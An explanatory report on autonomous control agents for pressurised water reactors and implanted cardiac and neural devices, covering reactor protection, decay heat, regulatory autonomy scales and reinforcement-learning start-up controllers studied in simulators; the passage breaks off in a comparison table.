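# Autonomous agents in nuclear power plants and implanted medical devices, and the assurance they require

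## How reactors and implanted devices are controlled and protected

An autonomous agent is software that observes a process, chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out without a human approving each one. Engineers have built such software, or are trying to, for nuclear power plants and implanted medical devices, where a wrong action can kill. For decades, implants have made treatment decisions with no human involved, mostly by following fixed rules, while learned control of a real reactor has so far reached only a low-power research reactor with its own safety systems in charge. Relying on an agent in either field should require assurance, meaning the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Judging that evidence takes some knowledge of what the software would control and of the existing safeguards that could keep a bad command from causing harm.

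### The pressurised water reactor

The pressurised water reactor is the most common kind of power reactor. Its heat comes from fission, in which a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron and splits, releasing heat and two or three new neutrons. Some of these neutrons split other nuclei. If each fission causes on average exactly one more, power stays constant and engineers call the reactor critical, a term that describes normal operation and does not imply danger.

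Operators control a reactor's power by changing how many neutrons remain to cause fission. *The Fission Process and Heat Production*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training chapter, describes two neutron absorbers they use. Control rods act within seconds, lowering power as they enter the core and raising it as they leave. Boron dissolved in the cooling water adjusts power more slowly, over hours or longer. The water itself also helps keep power steady. It slows neutrons, which makes uranium-235 more likely to absorb them. When the water heats up, it becomes less dense, so more neutrons escape and power tends to fall.

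The water that cools the core circulates in a closed loop. The NRC's *Pressurized Water Reactor (PWR) Systems* describes plants with two to four reactor coolant pumps, each moving around 100,000 gallons a minute, or more than six cubic metres a second. The hot water flows from the core through thousands of tubes inside a steam generator. A separate supply of water around the tubes boils into steam that drives the turbine, so this steam carries little or no radioactive material. A tank called the pressuriser, partly full of steam, connects to the loop and keeps its pressure high enough that the water in the core stays almost entirely liquid.

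### Three layers of control

Automatic control handles routine adjustments through fixed rules that map a measurement to an action, with no choice among goals or strategies. If pressure drifts below its set value, electrical heaters in the pressuriser boil more water into steam, which raises the pressure. If pressure drifts too high, a valve sprays in cooler water, which condenses some of the steam. If it keeps rising, relief valves open, then safety valves. Similar loops hold the water level in the steam generators and, in many plants, move control rods to keep the coolant near its intended temperature.

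Operators supervise these loops from the control room and do by hand what the loops do not cover. An NRC outline of a normal start-up gives a feel for the division of labour. The operators start the coolant pumps, bring the reactor to criticality, start a main feedwater pump and connect the generator to the grid, and only then switch the steam generator level control to automatic. They follow written procedures throughout, and the procedures differ according to the state of the plant:

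- Normal operation covers start-up, running at power and planned shutdown, with every important measurement inside its limits.
- Abnormal operation begins when something has failed or drifted (a lost pump, a faulty sensor) but the plant can still recover without its emergency equipment, often with the reactor still at power.
- Emergency operation begins when the reactor has shut down automatically because of a fault, or should have, or when safety equipment has had to start.

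The exact boundaries vary between plants and countries. In American law, the NRC's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* classify a turbine trip, or the loss of all power from the grid, as a condition of normal operation, because a plant should expect it at least once in its life.

The protection system is separate equipment that shuts the reactor down or starts safety equipment when a measurement crosses a set limit. In the pressure example, if the heaters cannot stop the fall, the protection system drops the control rods into the core when pressure reaches a preset value. This rapid shutdown, known as a trip or scram, takes two to four seconds. The same system starts emergency cooling if the loop leaks. In the typical design that the NRC's manual describes, high-pressure pumps handle small breaks and low-pressure pumps handle large ones. Each set has two pumps, either of which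 can supply enough water alone. Tanks of borated water under compressed nitrogen also empty into the loop when its pressure drops far enough, and they need no electricity.

The NRC criteria set several requirements for the protection system that matter for any future agent. No single failure may disable it. If it loses power, it must enter a safe state or one the designer has shown to be acceptable. It must remain fully able to do its job when a control system fails, and it must keep the fuel within limits after any single malfunction of the equipment that controls the chain reaction, such as an accidental withdrawal of rods. Under these rules, an agent that moved the rods badly would be much like any other faulty controller, as long as it could not access the protection equipment. The comparison is imperfect because the last rule covers a single malfunction, and software controlling rods,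 boron and pumps could get several things wrong at once.

### Heat after shutdown

Dropping the control rods stops the chain reaction, but the fuel still produces a good deal of heat because the fragments of split uranium are radioactive and warm it as they decay. Engineers call this decay heat, and no control system can change the rate at which the fuel produces it.

A formula known as the Borst-Wheeler function gives its approximate size. In Hokkaido University's *Borst-Wheeler関数による崩壊熱の予測精度* (2025), a short note on how accurate the formula is, it reads:

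P(t) = 0.066 × P₀ × [ t^(−0.2) − (T + t)^(−0.2) ]

Here P₀ is the reactor's operating power, T is how long it ran, and t is the time since shutdown, both in seconds. *Nuclear Safety*, a set of lecture notes from Brigham Young University, gives the same expression and the emission rates behind it. The fragments from one fission emit beta and gamma radiation at a combined rate of about 2.66 × t^(−1.2) million electronvolts (MeV) per second. Summing that over every fission in the running period changes the 2.66 to 13.3 and the exponent to −0.2. Dividing by the roughly 200 MeV that each fission releases in total gives the constant, 0.066.

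A reactor of 3,000 megawatts (MW) thermal would supply about 1,000 MW of electricity. After a year at full power, T is about 31.5 million seconds, and the second term in the brackets is close to 0.032 for the first day after shutdown.

- One second after shutdown: 198 × (1 − 0.032) = 192 MW, or 6.4% of full power.
- One hour after: about 32 MW.
- One day after: 198 × (0.103 − 0.032) = 14 MW, or about 0.5%.
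- Ten days after: about 7 MW.

Hokkaido University gives the formula's accuracy as within 20% from one second to about 12 days. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* gives higher, rounder figures of 2% of full power in the first hour and 1%, or 30 MW here, within the first day. Touran (2011), a nuclear engineer, puts the level below 1% within a day, which fits either value. The higher figure is probably a cautious rounding, since according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat*, formulas of this family should already overstate the heat by up to a factor of two. In the first seconds, the formula instead understates the heat because it leaves out the fissions that continue briefly after the rods drop. In one case that BYU works through, these fissions still supply about 6% of full power at first and just under 2% after 100 seconds. The heat load immediately after a trip is therefore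 closer to double the 192 MW.

Even 14 MW of heat will boil off about 20 tonnes of water an hour. If nothing replaces that water, the fuel heats up. According to the NRC chapter, the fuel's metal cladding is damaged above about 980 °C, and significant fuel damage occurs at sustained temperatures above about 1,200 °C. After a trip, auxiliary pumps first feed water to the steam generators, where it boils and carries the heat away as steam. Once temperature and pressure have come down, a residual heat removal system pumps the reactor's own water through a heat exchanger, and two further water circuits carry the heat outdoors. At shutdown the coolant will circulate through the core by natural convection, without the large coolant pumps, but other equipment must still remove heat from the coolant. Most of that equipment needs electricity, which comes from the grid or, if the grid fails, from on-site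 diesel generators, according to the NRC. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out the generators and three cores melted.

### Implanted devices

An implant's control problem is smaller and faster than a reactor's. In a healthy heart, a patch of tissue at the top of the right atrium fires an electrical pulse that makes the upper chambers contract. After a short delay, the pulse spreads through the lower chambers (the ventricles), which pump the blood out. A pacemaker treats a heart that beats too slowly or in which the pulse fails to get through. *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker*, by Jiang, Pajic and colleagues, describes the common two-lead type, which has one wire fixed in the right atrium and one in the right ventricle. The device senses the heart's own electrical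 activity through these wires, and if it detects none before a deadline, it delivers a small pulse that makes the muscle contract. A typical setting keeps the ventricles beating at least once a second, but the device cannot slow a heart that beats too fast.

An implantable defibrillator treats dangerously fast heart rhythms. It measures the same kind of signal and checks how fast the ventricles are beating and, in many models, the shape of the signal. It can deliver a short burst of rapid pulses to interrupt the rhythm or, if that fails or the rhythm is too disordered, a shock of tens of joules. Ventricular fibrillation, the worst of these rhythms, stops the heart from pumping and kills within minutes, so the device must act without waiting for human approval. Shocking a harmless rhythm is also an error, because the shock hurts and occasionally causes the kind of dangerous rhythm the device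 is meant to treat.

Neurostimulators treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, epilepsy and chronic pain by sending trains of small electrical pulses to the brain, the spinal cord or a nerve. Many repeat a preset pattern without measuring anything about the patient's condition. A closed-loop implant measures a body signal and adjusts its therapy in response. For a neurostimulator, that signal is usually the electrical activity of nearby nerve tissue.

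A cardiologist, neurologist, specialist nurse or technician chooses the implant's settings using a programming unit, which is held near the patient and exchanges data with the implant by short-range radio. In the pacemaker that Jiang and colleagues modelled, the timing values stay fixed until someone reprograms them. Patients with neurostimulators can often adjust the strength of stimulation within a range that the clinic allows, but patients with pacemakers normally adjust nothing. Many implants report to the clinic through a monitor at home. In an emergency, a bystander can do little else to control the implant than hold a magnet over the chest, which makes most pacemakers pace at a fixed rate and stops most defibrillators from giving shocks.

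Implanted devices are hard to reach and have little energy. A sealed battery has to last for years, commonly between five and fifteen, and every calculation and radio message drains it, which rules out heavier computation. Some neurostimulators recharge through the skin. For other devices, a flat battery means surgery and a risk of infection, and old wires in the heart are harder to remove than the unit itself. *Cyber-Physical Modeling of Implantable Cardiac Medical Devices* (Jiang, Pajic and Mangharam, 2011) reports that pacemakers and defibrillators contain more than 80,000 to 100,000 lines of code, and that software failures come from design and development, not from the corrosion or fatigue that can break a wire. A defect in one implant is therefore present in every other implant that runs the same code, even if only some patients ever have the heart rhythm that exposes it.

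### Reinforcement learning

Engineers wrote the automatic rules described so far. Reinforcement learning instead produces a rule, called a policy, by trial and error. To raise a reactor from 80% to 100% power, for example, the program might receive the reactor's state (present power, coolant temperature, pressure and rod positions) once a second. It then picks an action, such as withdrawing the rods one step, inserting them one step or holding them still. After each action it receives a reward, a number calculated from a formula the designers chose. The formula might be minus the gap between actual and demanded power, with a large deduction if a temperature passes its limit. Over many runs, the training algorithm changes the policy so that actions which led to a higher total reward become more likely. It uses the total because a fast withdrawal closes the gap now but may overshoot the demanded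 power a minute later. Early attempts are close to random, so training normally takes place in a simulator, a program that calculates how the plant would respond. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes an elaborate simulator for Purdue University's research reactor. It combines physics calculations of neutrons and heat with faster learned approximations, and it exchanges data with the real reactor while the reactor runs. Its purpose is to forecast and to recommend control actions, but a policy could in principle be trained on a similar model. The policy would then learn the model's errors along with its physics, and if the reward formula left out something important, such as wear on the rod drives, nothing in the training would push the policy to limit it.

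### The two settings compared

The entries below are orders of magnitude, and individual plants, devices and patients differ.

| | Power reactor | Implanted device |
|---|---|---|
| Time available to act | Seconds for an automatic trip; minutes to hours for operators; cooling for days or weeks afterwards | About a second for a pacemaker; seconds to a few minutes for a defibrillator; milliseconds to days for a neurostimulator |
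| Is "off" safe? | Only while something removes the decay heat | Depends on the patient: some hearts stop without pacing, a disabled defibrillator leaves its wearer unprotected, and symptoms may return without neurostimulation |
| Units in use | A little over 400 worldwide | Millions |
| Who can intervene | Operators on shift day and night | Clinic staff with a programming unit, usually by appointment; emergency staff with a magnet, to a limited extent |

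## What makes a system an autonomous agent

The heaters that maintain a reactor's pressure, the protection system that drops its control rods and a defibrillator that shocks a heart all act without human approval. Whether any of them is an autonomous agent depends on the definition, and published definitions differ. Much of the disagreement comes from conflating four properties that a system can have separately: being automatic, adaptive, learned or autonomous.

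### Four separate properties

A controller's rule can be written as a = f(x; θ), where x is what the system measures, a is the action, f is the form of the rule, and θ is the numbers in the rule, such as the pressure at which the heaters come on.

An automatic system goes from input x to action a with no human step in between. Automatic control is the narrower case in which the system doesn't choose its goal or strategy, as in the heater loop. The loop would stop being automatic if an operator had to confirm each switch-on.

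An adaptive system changes θ while it is in service. *Numerical Demonstration of Multiple Actuator Constraint Enforcement Algorithm* (Dave, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls for reactor control software that can accommodate changes in the plant itself, such as fouling. The heater loop would become adaptive if designers added a routine that measured how fast the ageing heaters raise the pressure and adjusted the switching point accordingly. It would stop being adaptive if θ were frozen. People who work on implants use the word more loosely. "Adaptive" deep brain stimulation usually means stimulation whose strength follows a brain signal, and a fixed rule can do that, since θ stays constant while a changes with x.

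A system is learned if its θ came from training on data or from trial and error, rather than from an engineer who wrote it down. The difference may not be apparent in the system's behaviour. If an engineer trained a neural network to reproduce the heater rule exactly, the plant would run as before. A learned system is also adaptive only if its training continues after installation.

Like an automatic system, an autonomous system acts without human approval, but it also chooses among actions to reach a goal. To turn the automatic heater loop into an agent, designers would have to give it alternatives (heaters, spray, a small cut in reactor power) and a goal for comparing them, such as staying within the pressure band with the least wear. If a human had to approve its choices, it would be an adviser.

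An autonomous agent does not have to learn. *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (2020) describes an earlier supervisory controller for small modular reactors that made decisions using fault trees and event trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine and what can follow from them. An agent also does not have to replace the automatic control loops. *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (Dave, 2022) describes a supervisory layer placed on top of a low-level control layer in a planned 320 MW reactor cooled by molten fluoride salt. The supervisory layer is meant to keep the plant within its constraints during routine changes in operation.

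The boundary between automatic and autonomous is the least firm of these. A trained policy whose θ no longer changes is also a fixed function from measurements to actions, so following a fixed rule does not by itself show that a system lacks autonomy. The difference is how much the rule has to determine. The heater loop has one action and one reason for taking it, while an agent in charge of a start-up could reach the same power by many routes, some riskier than others. This is a matter of degree, and reasonable people will classify borderline systems differently.

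Some definitions require much less. *The Advances in Computer Vision That Are Enabling More Autonomous Actions*, a review of surgical technology, counts an action as autonomous if the device interprets sensor data before deciding whether to act. The review compares two powered surgical staplers. One fires when the surgeon activates it, and the other first measures the tissue and will not fire if the tissue is too thick or too thin. By this test, the heater loop, which reads a pressure gauge, and most thermostats would arguably be autonomous too.

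### The nuclear regulator's levels

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 (NUREG-2261) sets out a "notional" scale of AI and autonomy levels.

| Level | Who decides | Use in a nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI not used | (no entry) | No AI or autonomy in systems or processes |
| 1: Insight | A human, assisted by a machine | Optimisation, operational guidance or business automation that would not affect plant safety, security or control |
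| 2: Collaboration | A human, augmented by a machine | Algorithms make recommendations that could affect safety, security or control; a human vets them and carries them out |
| 3: Operation | A machine, supervised by a human | Algorithms make decisions and conduct operations that could affect safety, security or control, with human oversight |
| 4: Fully autonomous | A machine, with no human intervention | An algorithm is responsible for operation, control and "intelligent adaptation", without relying on human intervention or oversight |

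The scale measures two things at once. The main change from level 1 to level 2 is in what the software's output could affect, and from level 2 upwards it is in what the human does. Level 3 requires oversight and level 4 adds adaptation, so an unsupervised policy with fixed parameters has no clear place on the scale.

A footnote in the plan distinguishes automation from autonomy. Automation follows "pre-defined, prescriptive rules", and the NRC gives reactor protection as its example. In an autonomous system, training an algorithm on data determines both what the system does and when. This definition equates autonomy with learning, so a trained network that only switched the heaters would count as autonomous, while the controller built on fault trees would count as automation however many options it compared.

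### Degrees of autonomy in medical equipment

The nearest medical counterpart is the technical report IEC TR 60601-4-1, *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), which experts from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) prepared together. The working group started from ISO's definition of autonomy for robots, which is the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. This definition applies regardless of how the designers arrived at the rule the system follows.

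The IEC report breaks a job into four tasks: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and executing it. A human or a computer can do each task. *Towards Autonomous Navigation in Endovascular Interventions* (2025) expresses this as a formula, DoA = F{G, E, M, S}, where the degree of autonomy (DoA) runs from 0 for a fully manual system to 1 for full autonomy. The function F can be chosen in different ways, and an annex to the IEC report describes descriptive, binary and weighted classification methods as three examples. In the simplest version, each task the computer performs might add a quarter. A system that monitored and executed, while a human generated and selected the options, would then score 0.5.

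IEC's report recommends against using "automatic" for degrees of autonomy and advises care with "autonomous", since people use it for a high degree without specifying what counts as high. The report is guidance and sets no requirements. It also does not formally cover the implantable parts of active implants. According to VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, the IEC 60601 series excludes those parts, which come under a separate series, ISO 14708. The report's worked examples do include an automated external defibrillator.

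IEC is preparing a replacement, *Medical electrical equipment*, which was registered on 1 April 2026, according to its project record. The record uses "level" of autonomy instead of "degree". The replacement's scope adds medical device software, including types outside the 60601 series, so manufacturers of implants may be able to use it.

### Four hard cases

The table applies both scales to four systems. The IEC column adds a quarter for each task the computer performs, an illustrative score rather than an official one. The NRC does not regulate defibrillators, so their NRC entry is by analogy.

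| System | Properties | NRC level | IEC tasks, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor trip | Automatic | 0 | 0.5, or 1 if the designers' choices count as the machine's |
| Implanted defibrillator with written rules | Automatic, with a narrow choice of therapy | 0 by the footnote, 4 by who decides | 0.75, or 1 on the same reading |
| Program that recommends rod movements, always accepted | An adviser, learned or written | 2 on paper, 3 in effect | 0.5 on paper, 0.75 in effect |
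| Learned controller for one auxiliary rod | Learned and autonomous | 3 if operators watch it, unclear if not | 1 |

The reactor trip is fast and unsupervised, but it has one rule and one action. Its designers generated the options and selected among them years earlier. The score is unstable because the IEC scheme does not make clear whether to credit those tasks to a human or to the machine. The trip could become an agent only if designers let it choose between, say, a full shutdown and a partial cut in power. Few would want that, since much of a trip's value comes from having no such choice to make.

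An implanted defibrillator chooses between waiting, rapid pulses and a shock by classifying the heart rhythm under rules that a clinician has set. It therefore fits the definition of an agent, though a narrow one, even though every branch of the decision may be a written rule. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Transformed Health Ecosystems* also lists autonomous implanted devices among its examples. The device is hard to place in the NRC table. Its lack of a trained algorithm suggests level 0, but it makes decisions with no human intervention, which is the heading of level 4. If the manufacturer replaced the written classifier with a trained one that had the same inputs and therapies, the footnote's objection to level 4 would no longer apply, but the IEC score would not change.

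On medical scales, a system that follows fixed rules can generally still count as autonomous. *Surgery 4.0* rates laser eye surgery at level 4 on a surgical scale that ends at 5, because the lasers cut in a programmed sequence once the surgeon has set the parameters and docked the eye. Under the NRC footnote, the same machine would count as automation rather than autonomy.

The program that recommends rod movements has the opposite problem, because its label depends on what the operator does. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* sets out a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan that divides such systems more finely. In levels 2 to 4 the system offers options or recommends one, at level 5 it acts once the user approves, and at level 6 the user has a limited time to veto. These levels describe the system's design, not how often the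 operator disagrees with it. Even if the operator accepts every recommendation, the program may be flawless or the operator may have stopped checking. Trainers could distinguish the two cases by giving the operator some bad recommendations in a simulator and counting how many were accepted. If all of them were, the software would in effect be choosing the rod movements, whatever its label. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper from the Halden nuclear research project in Norway, Bye (2026) suggests, as "a wild idea", a similar system that mixes good and bad advice at random to keep operators engaged.

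The auxiliary-rod controller scores highest in the IEC column and can do the least damage. Suppose the rod's whole permitted travel changes the number of neutrons from one generation to the next by 0.1%. About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 fission emerge late, up to a minute or so after the fission. As long as the rod's effect stays well below that share, the chain reaction needs the late neutrons to grow, which limits how fast it can grow. From steady power, the worst single command would take around a minute to triple the reactor's output, far longer than a trip takes. This holds for any policy, trained or written, provided that the limits on the rod are enforced outside the software and the trip works.

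### Does more autonomy demand more assurance?

The NRC notes that higher levels rely less on human intervention or oversight and "may require greater regulatory scrutiny". A firmer version of this is common, and it needs four premises:

1. The more a system decides without a human, the fewer of its errors a human can stop before they take effect.
2. Nothing else makes up for the lost human check, so more errors reach the reactor or the patient.
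3. Those errors can do serious harm.
4. The assurance a system needs rises with the harm to expect from it.

The argument's conclusion is that a more autonomous system needs more assurance. Premise 4 is hard to dispute, but each of the other premises fails in at least one of the hard cases. Premise 1 depends on there being a human who could have stopped the error. When a patient with an implanted defibrillator collapses alone, nobody can approve the shock in time. An operator who accepts every recommendation will not stop an error either.

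Premise 2 holds only if humans remove more errors than they add and no other safeguard takes over. IEC's reasons for increasing autonomy include faster reactions, more consistent procedures and a lower overall risk. It also warns that the airline industry often introduced more autonomy to control risk, but that in numerous cases this autonomy was a major contributor to a fatal accident. Premise 3 does not hold for the auxiliary rod.

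The harm to expect from a system over a year is roughly the number of wrong actions it takes, times the chance that nothing stops each one, times the harm each one does. Autonomy affects the chance that nothing stops a wrong action. Removing a human who would have caught nine in ten makes that chance ten times higher. Limiting the software to one control rod that has little effect on the reactor's power may reduce the harm per action by a much larger factor.

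On the alternative view, assurance should depend on a system's authority and the harm it can do. The reactor trip system is the usual counterexample to the argument that assurance should simply rise with the level of autonomy. It is at level 0, with no AI and no choices to make, yet the NRC's design criteria require it to withstand any single failure.

I doubt that the trip fully settles the argument. A defender of the autonomy view can answer that more autonomy demands more assurance when other things are equal, and that a trip and an office program differ in more than autonomy. The defender can also cite the ISO definition, under which the trip is highly autonomous because it performs its task based on sensing, without human intervention. The heavy assurance it receives is then consistent with the autonomy view.

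Comparing the trip with the heater loop avoids both replies. Neither has a human in it, and each follows one written rule, so any definition will give them much the same autonomy. Yet the trip needs far stronger evidence, because it has to work when the heater loop has failed, while the heater loop has the trip as a backup. The two systems differ in what depends on them. Authority in this sense has to include the harm from failing to act, since dropping the rods unnecessarily is usually a lesser error than failing to drop them when needed. A defibrillator can do serious harm both by giving a needless shock and by failing to give a needed one.

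Autonomy still affects the assurance a system needs. If the rod-recommending program drove the rods directly, the software, the rods and the worst outcome would all be the same, but operators would no longer check its recommendations. The program would then need evidence good enough to replace that check, and it would have needed this evidence already if operators had not really been catching its mistakes. Chinzei's *Regulatory Science of AI Based Medical Systems*, a set of slides from a Japanese government research institute, cites the IEC report for the point that degree of autonomy "does not directly correlate to risk level". That seems right, and autonomy could still affect risk indirectly by removing the human check.

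A weak point of the authority view is that authority can be hard to bound. An advisory system has no formal authority but may have a great deal in practice. Bye argues that engineers can test a learned controller for its intended use if they confine its inputs and outputs, and that the safety claim may then rest on the conventional systems around it. He also asks what the criteria for confinement are, and whether hidden links or unforeseen common-cause failures (in which a single fault disables several safeguards together) could defeat it.

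Some recent schemes record authority separately. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* considers how much of a decision is delegated, how reversible a failure would be and how much it could hurt the patient. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, grades autonomy and human contact on separate scales and then links them, so that a robot carrying out clinical actions on a body may only assist staff under continuous supervision. This limit is sensible for a robot on a ward, but it would rule out an implanted defibrillator, which has to act when no staff are present.

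How a system works internally still affects how hard it is to gather the evidence. Bye holds that the requirements should not change with the technology, and he contrasts the 94% accuracy that AI engineers may find good enough with the failure rates of around one in a million that nuclear process control requires. An engineer can check a single-threshold trip rule case by case, but a policy with twenty input measurements has far too many combinations for that. A policy that keeps learning may also drift from the behaviour the engineer checked. *ARC* addresses this drift by capping the autonomy of systems whose behaviour may change between revalidations.

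## Agents for normal reactor operation

The automatic loops leave operators few decisions at steady full power, but start-up, changes of power and shutdown require much more manual work. Researchers, especially in South Korea, have used machine learning to build agents for these periods, and nearly all these agents have run only in simulators.

### Why start-up and shutdown remain manual

During a maintenance outage, the water in a pressurised water reactor sits at room temperature and atmospheric pressure. *Deep reinforcement learning for a multi-objective operation in a nuclear power plant* (Bae, Kim and Lee, 2023) describes how operators heat it up again, which generally takes more than eight hours. The coolant pumps, the pressuriser's heaters and the fuel's decay heat all warm the water. Operators control how fast it warms by adjusting a valve on the heat exchanger that removes heat.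 Because the water expands, they also add water through a charging valve, drain it through a letdown valve and spray cooler water into the pressuriser. One valve can affect several things at once. Opening the charging valve, for example, raises both the water level and the pressure.

Conventional automatic control suits this job poorly. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller adjusts one device according to the error in one measurement, how that error has accumulated and how fast it is changing. It can hold a pressure, but it cannot choose to delay correcting the water level until the pressure has recovered. Engineers can write rules for such choices, but only for situations they have foreseen. Kim, Bae and Lee (2023), in *Strategy to coordinate actions through a plant parameter prediction model*, note that designers built most automatic systems for power generation, when the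 plant is at its highest risk. Pressures and temperatures are much lower during start-up, so operators have to adjust the set points by hand even where a system is automatic.

Both papers cite human error as a reason to automate. Bae and colleagues report that human error caused 20 unplanned trips in Korean plants over a decade, four of them from control-room mistakes during start-up and shutdown. Kim and colleagues attribute only 18% of the unintended shutdowns during heat-up and cooldown to human error. Four trips in ten years is a small number, and a trip is usually the safe outcome. The case for automation therefore seems to rest at least as much on the operators' workload as on their mistakes.

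### An agent for pressure, level and temperature

Bae and colleagues trained a single agent to manage the coolant's pressure, volume and temperature together. The agent automates one of the six procedures in their simulator's start-up sequence. It takes over partway through the heat-up, once a pocket of steam has formed in the pressuriser, and the procedure ends at about 176 °C.

The agent receives twelve numbers, which are the current value, recent change, target, and gap between value and target for each of the three quantities. The pressuriser's water level stands in for volume. Once a minute the agent sets the charging, letdown and spray valves, the heat exchanger's discharge valve, and the power of a pressuriser heater. Earlier agents picked from a list of separate actions. If five valves can each open, close or stay put, that list already has 3⁵ = 243 entries, so Bae and colleagues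 had the agent output valve positions and heater power directly.

After each action, the agent receives a reward:

reward = 0.1 + r_P + r_V + r_T + r_C

- r_P is 10 if the pressure is within 1 kg/cm² (about 1 bar) of its target, and otherwise 0.
- r_V is 10 if the pressuriser level is within 2 percentage points of its target, and otherwise 0.
- r_T is 10 if the temperature is within 3 °C of its target, and otherwise 0.
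- r_C is −10 if the agent breaks an operating limit, and otherwise 0.

The constant 0.1 rewards the agent for keeping the run going. The run ends if the agent breaks either of two limits. The first keeps the pressuriser between 17% and 99% full, so that water covers the heaters and some steam remains. The second keeps pressure and temperature in a region where they do not overstress the metal of the coolant system.

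With this all-or-nothing scoring, the researchers did not have to decide how many degrees of temperature should count as much as one bar of pressure, which earlier designers had settled by trial and error. Its drawback is that the agent gets no credit for moving in the right direction.

The training algorithm, soft actor-critic, uses two kinds of neural network. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. The actor is the policy. For each device it outputs an average setting and a spread, and the program draws the actual setting at random from that distribution. The critic learns from the relation

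Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ × [ Q(s′, a′) − α × log π(a′ | s′) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The term π(a′ | s′) is the probability (strictly, the probability density) that the actor gives to the next action. If the actor spreads its choices widely, this value and its logarithm are low, so subtracting the logarithm raises the score. This acts as a bonus for varying actions, and α sets its size.

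The actor then trains to choose actions with a high Q while keeping some of this randomness. The agent tries different actions when their Q values are close, because the bonus then dominates, and settles on one when its Q is clearly higher. The algorithm can also reuse old experience. Bae and colleagues stored up to two million past steps and drew 128 of them at random after each run to update the networks.

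Random experiments were enough to find the right pressure and level, which change within minutes. Temperature takes hours to change, and agents trained this way almost never reached the target, so they had almost no successes to learn from. Bae and colleagues therefore used hindsight experience replay, which adds copies of stored records with the target changed to a state the agent reached. Suppose the target was 170 °C and the coolant reached only 121 °C. In the copy, the target becomes 121 °C, so the same actions count as a success. The copy is still accurate because those actions would have warmed the water in the same way whatever the target was. They did this for 5% of the stored steps, using the state reached three steps later as the new target.

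The agent trained in a compact nuclear simulator, a simplified model of a 1,000 MW Westinghouse plant, with several copies running in parallel. Each run lasted up to six simulated hours and started from one of three water levels. The targets were set at random, with pressure between 20 and 35 kg/cm², water level between 20% and 60%, and temperature between 110 and 180 °C. In run 200, the agent let the pressure fall too low and the run ended early. By about run 400 it could hold pressure and level, and by about run 4,200 it could raise the temperature as well. After 7,000 runs it met all three targets most of the time.

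The agent also learned an order of priority that nobody had programmed. It dealt with pressure first, then water level, then temperature, roughly in order of how long each takes. In run 7,011 it had to lower the water level, but draining water would also have lowered the pressure, which was already too low. It first raised the pressure by cutting heat removal while holding the level steady, then let the level fall.

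The agent still broke the limits in 24 of the last 194 runs, or about one in eight, which ended those runs early. Some of these failures may come from the deliberate randomness used in training, which the researchers switched off for later demonstrations. They describe those demonstrations as individual runs and give no failure rate, so the effect of removing the randomness is unknown.

Bae and colleagues attribute the agent's limit violations to an imbalance in its training experience. They count 71,400 steps with positive feedback added to the memory in the last 194 runs, and only 24 with negative feedback. (Six-hour runs would give 61,200 positive steps, but the imbalance would be nearly as large.) The reward formula probably contributes too. An agent that holds all three targets earns 30.1 a minute, so the penalty for breaking a limit is about a third of the reward for one such minute.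 The agent loses far more reward by missing the rest of the run, but training can still trade that loss against other rewards. Bae and colleagues say that a real agent would have to respect the limits strictly, even if it then missed its targets, and they suggest research on "safe" reinforcement learning as a way to achieve this.

In the demonstrations, the agent had to cool the plant, which it had never trained to do. It cooled the plant from 160 °C to 100 °C while reducing pressure and level, and reached all three new targets. In another cooldown, where only the pressure target changed, it let the level drift out of its band before bringing it back. It also had trouble adjusting pressure and level together at high temperature. The result is respectable for an untrained task, but a few runs give little evidence of where the agent would fail.

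Kim and colleagues, from the same group, had tried separate agents for pressure and level. Both agents controlled the charging and letdown valves, and sometimes one agent's command was to open a valve while the other's was to close it. To resolve these conflicts, the researchers trained nine neural networks, one for each possible combination of actions, to predict the plant's condition up to nine minutes ahead. The system then scored the predictions and chose the combination that best kept the plant within its operating conditions. A single agent avoids the conflict and the nine extra models, but the two-agent design records which options the system compared and why it chose one, which could help a reviewer.

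### Combining rules with learning

Much of a start-up procedure can be automated without learning, because steps such as connecting the generator have clear triggers. According to Bae and colleagues, an algorithm that Lee, Arigi and Kim published in 2020 used a learned agent only to choose whether to raise, lower or hold reactor power, and left the rest of the power increase to rule-based modules.

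Lee and Kim's *Autonomous Power-Increase Operation for a Small Modular Reactor Based on Task Analysis* (2026) applied a similar division to a small modular reactor. Many designs of this type put several reactors under one control room, which gives each operator more work. Lee and Kim sorted the steps of the procedure for raising power from 0% to 100%. Written if-then rules withdraw the control rods, run up the turbine, connect the generator and increase the load. A learned agent handles only boron dilution, in which adding water reduces the boron in the coolant and lets power rise. This step calls for continuous judgement because the operator has to slow the dilution before the power reaches its target.

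The agent either holds the boron concentration steady or reduces it by a set amount, such as 1, 2 or 5 parts per million. Its training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, also uses an actor and a critic, and limits how far each update can change the policy. Unusually, the agent's neural network receives coloured images of recent trends, rather than only the latest readings, in four signals: reactor power, boron concentration, the rate of power rise, and reactivity (a measure of how far the chain reaction is from exactly sustaining itself). From these trends, the network can detect how fast the power is approaching its target.

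On a training simulator from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the combined system reached full power in about seven and three-quarter hours. It kept the rate of power rise below a limit of 0.5 decades per minute, or roughly a tripling each minute. The learned agent controlled the reactor for nearly five of those hours, while power rose to 8% and held there, and the written rules controlled the rise from 8% to 100%.

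Lee and Kim compared three ways of doing the dilution:

| Controller | Time to reach 8% power | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One written rule | 9,809 s | Overshot and did not settle |
| Learned policy using raw readings | 12,161 s | Oscillated and did not settle |
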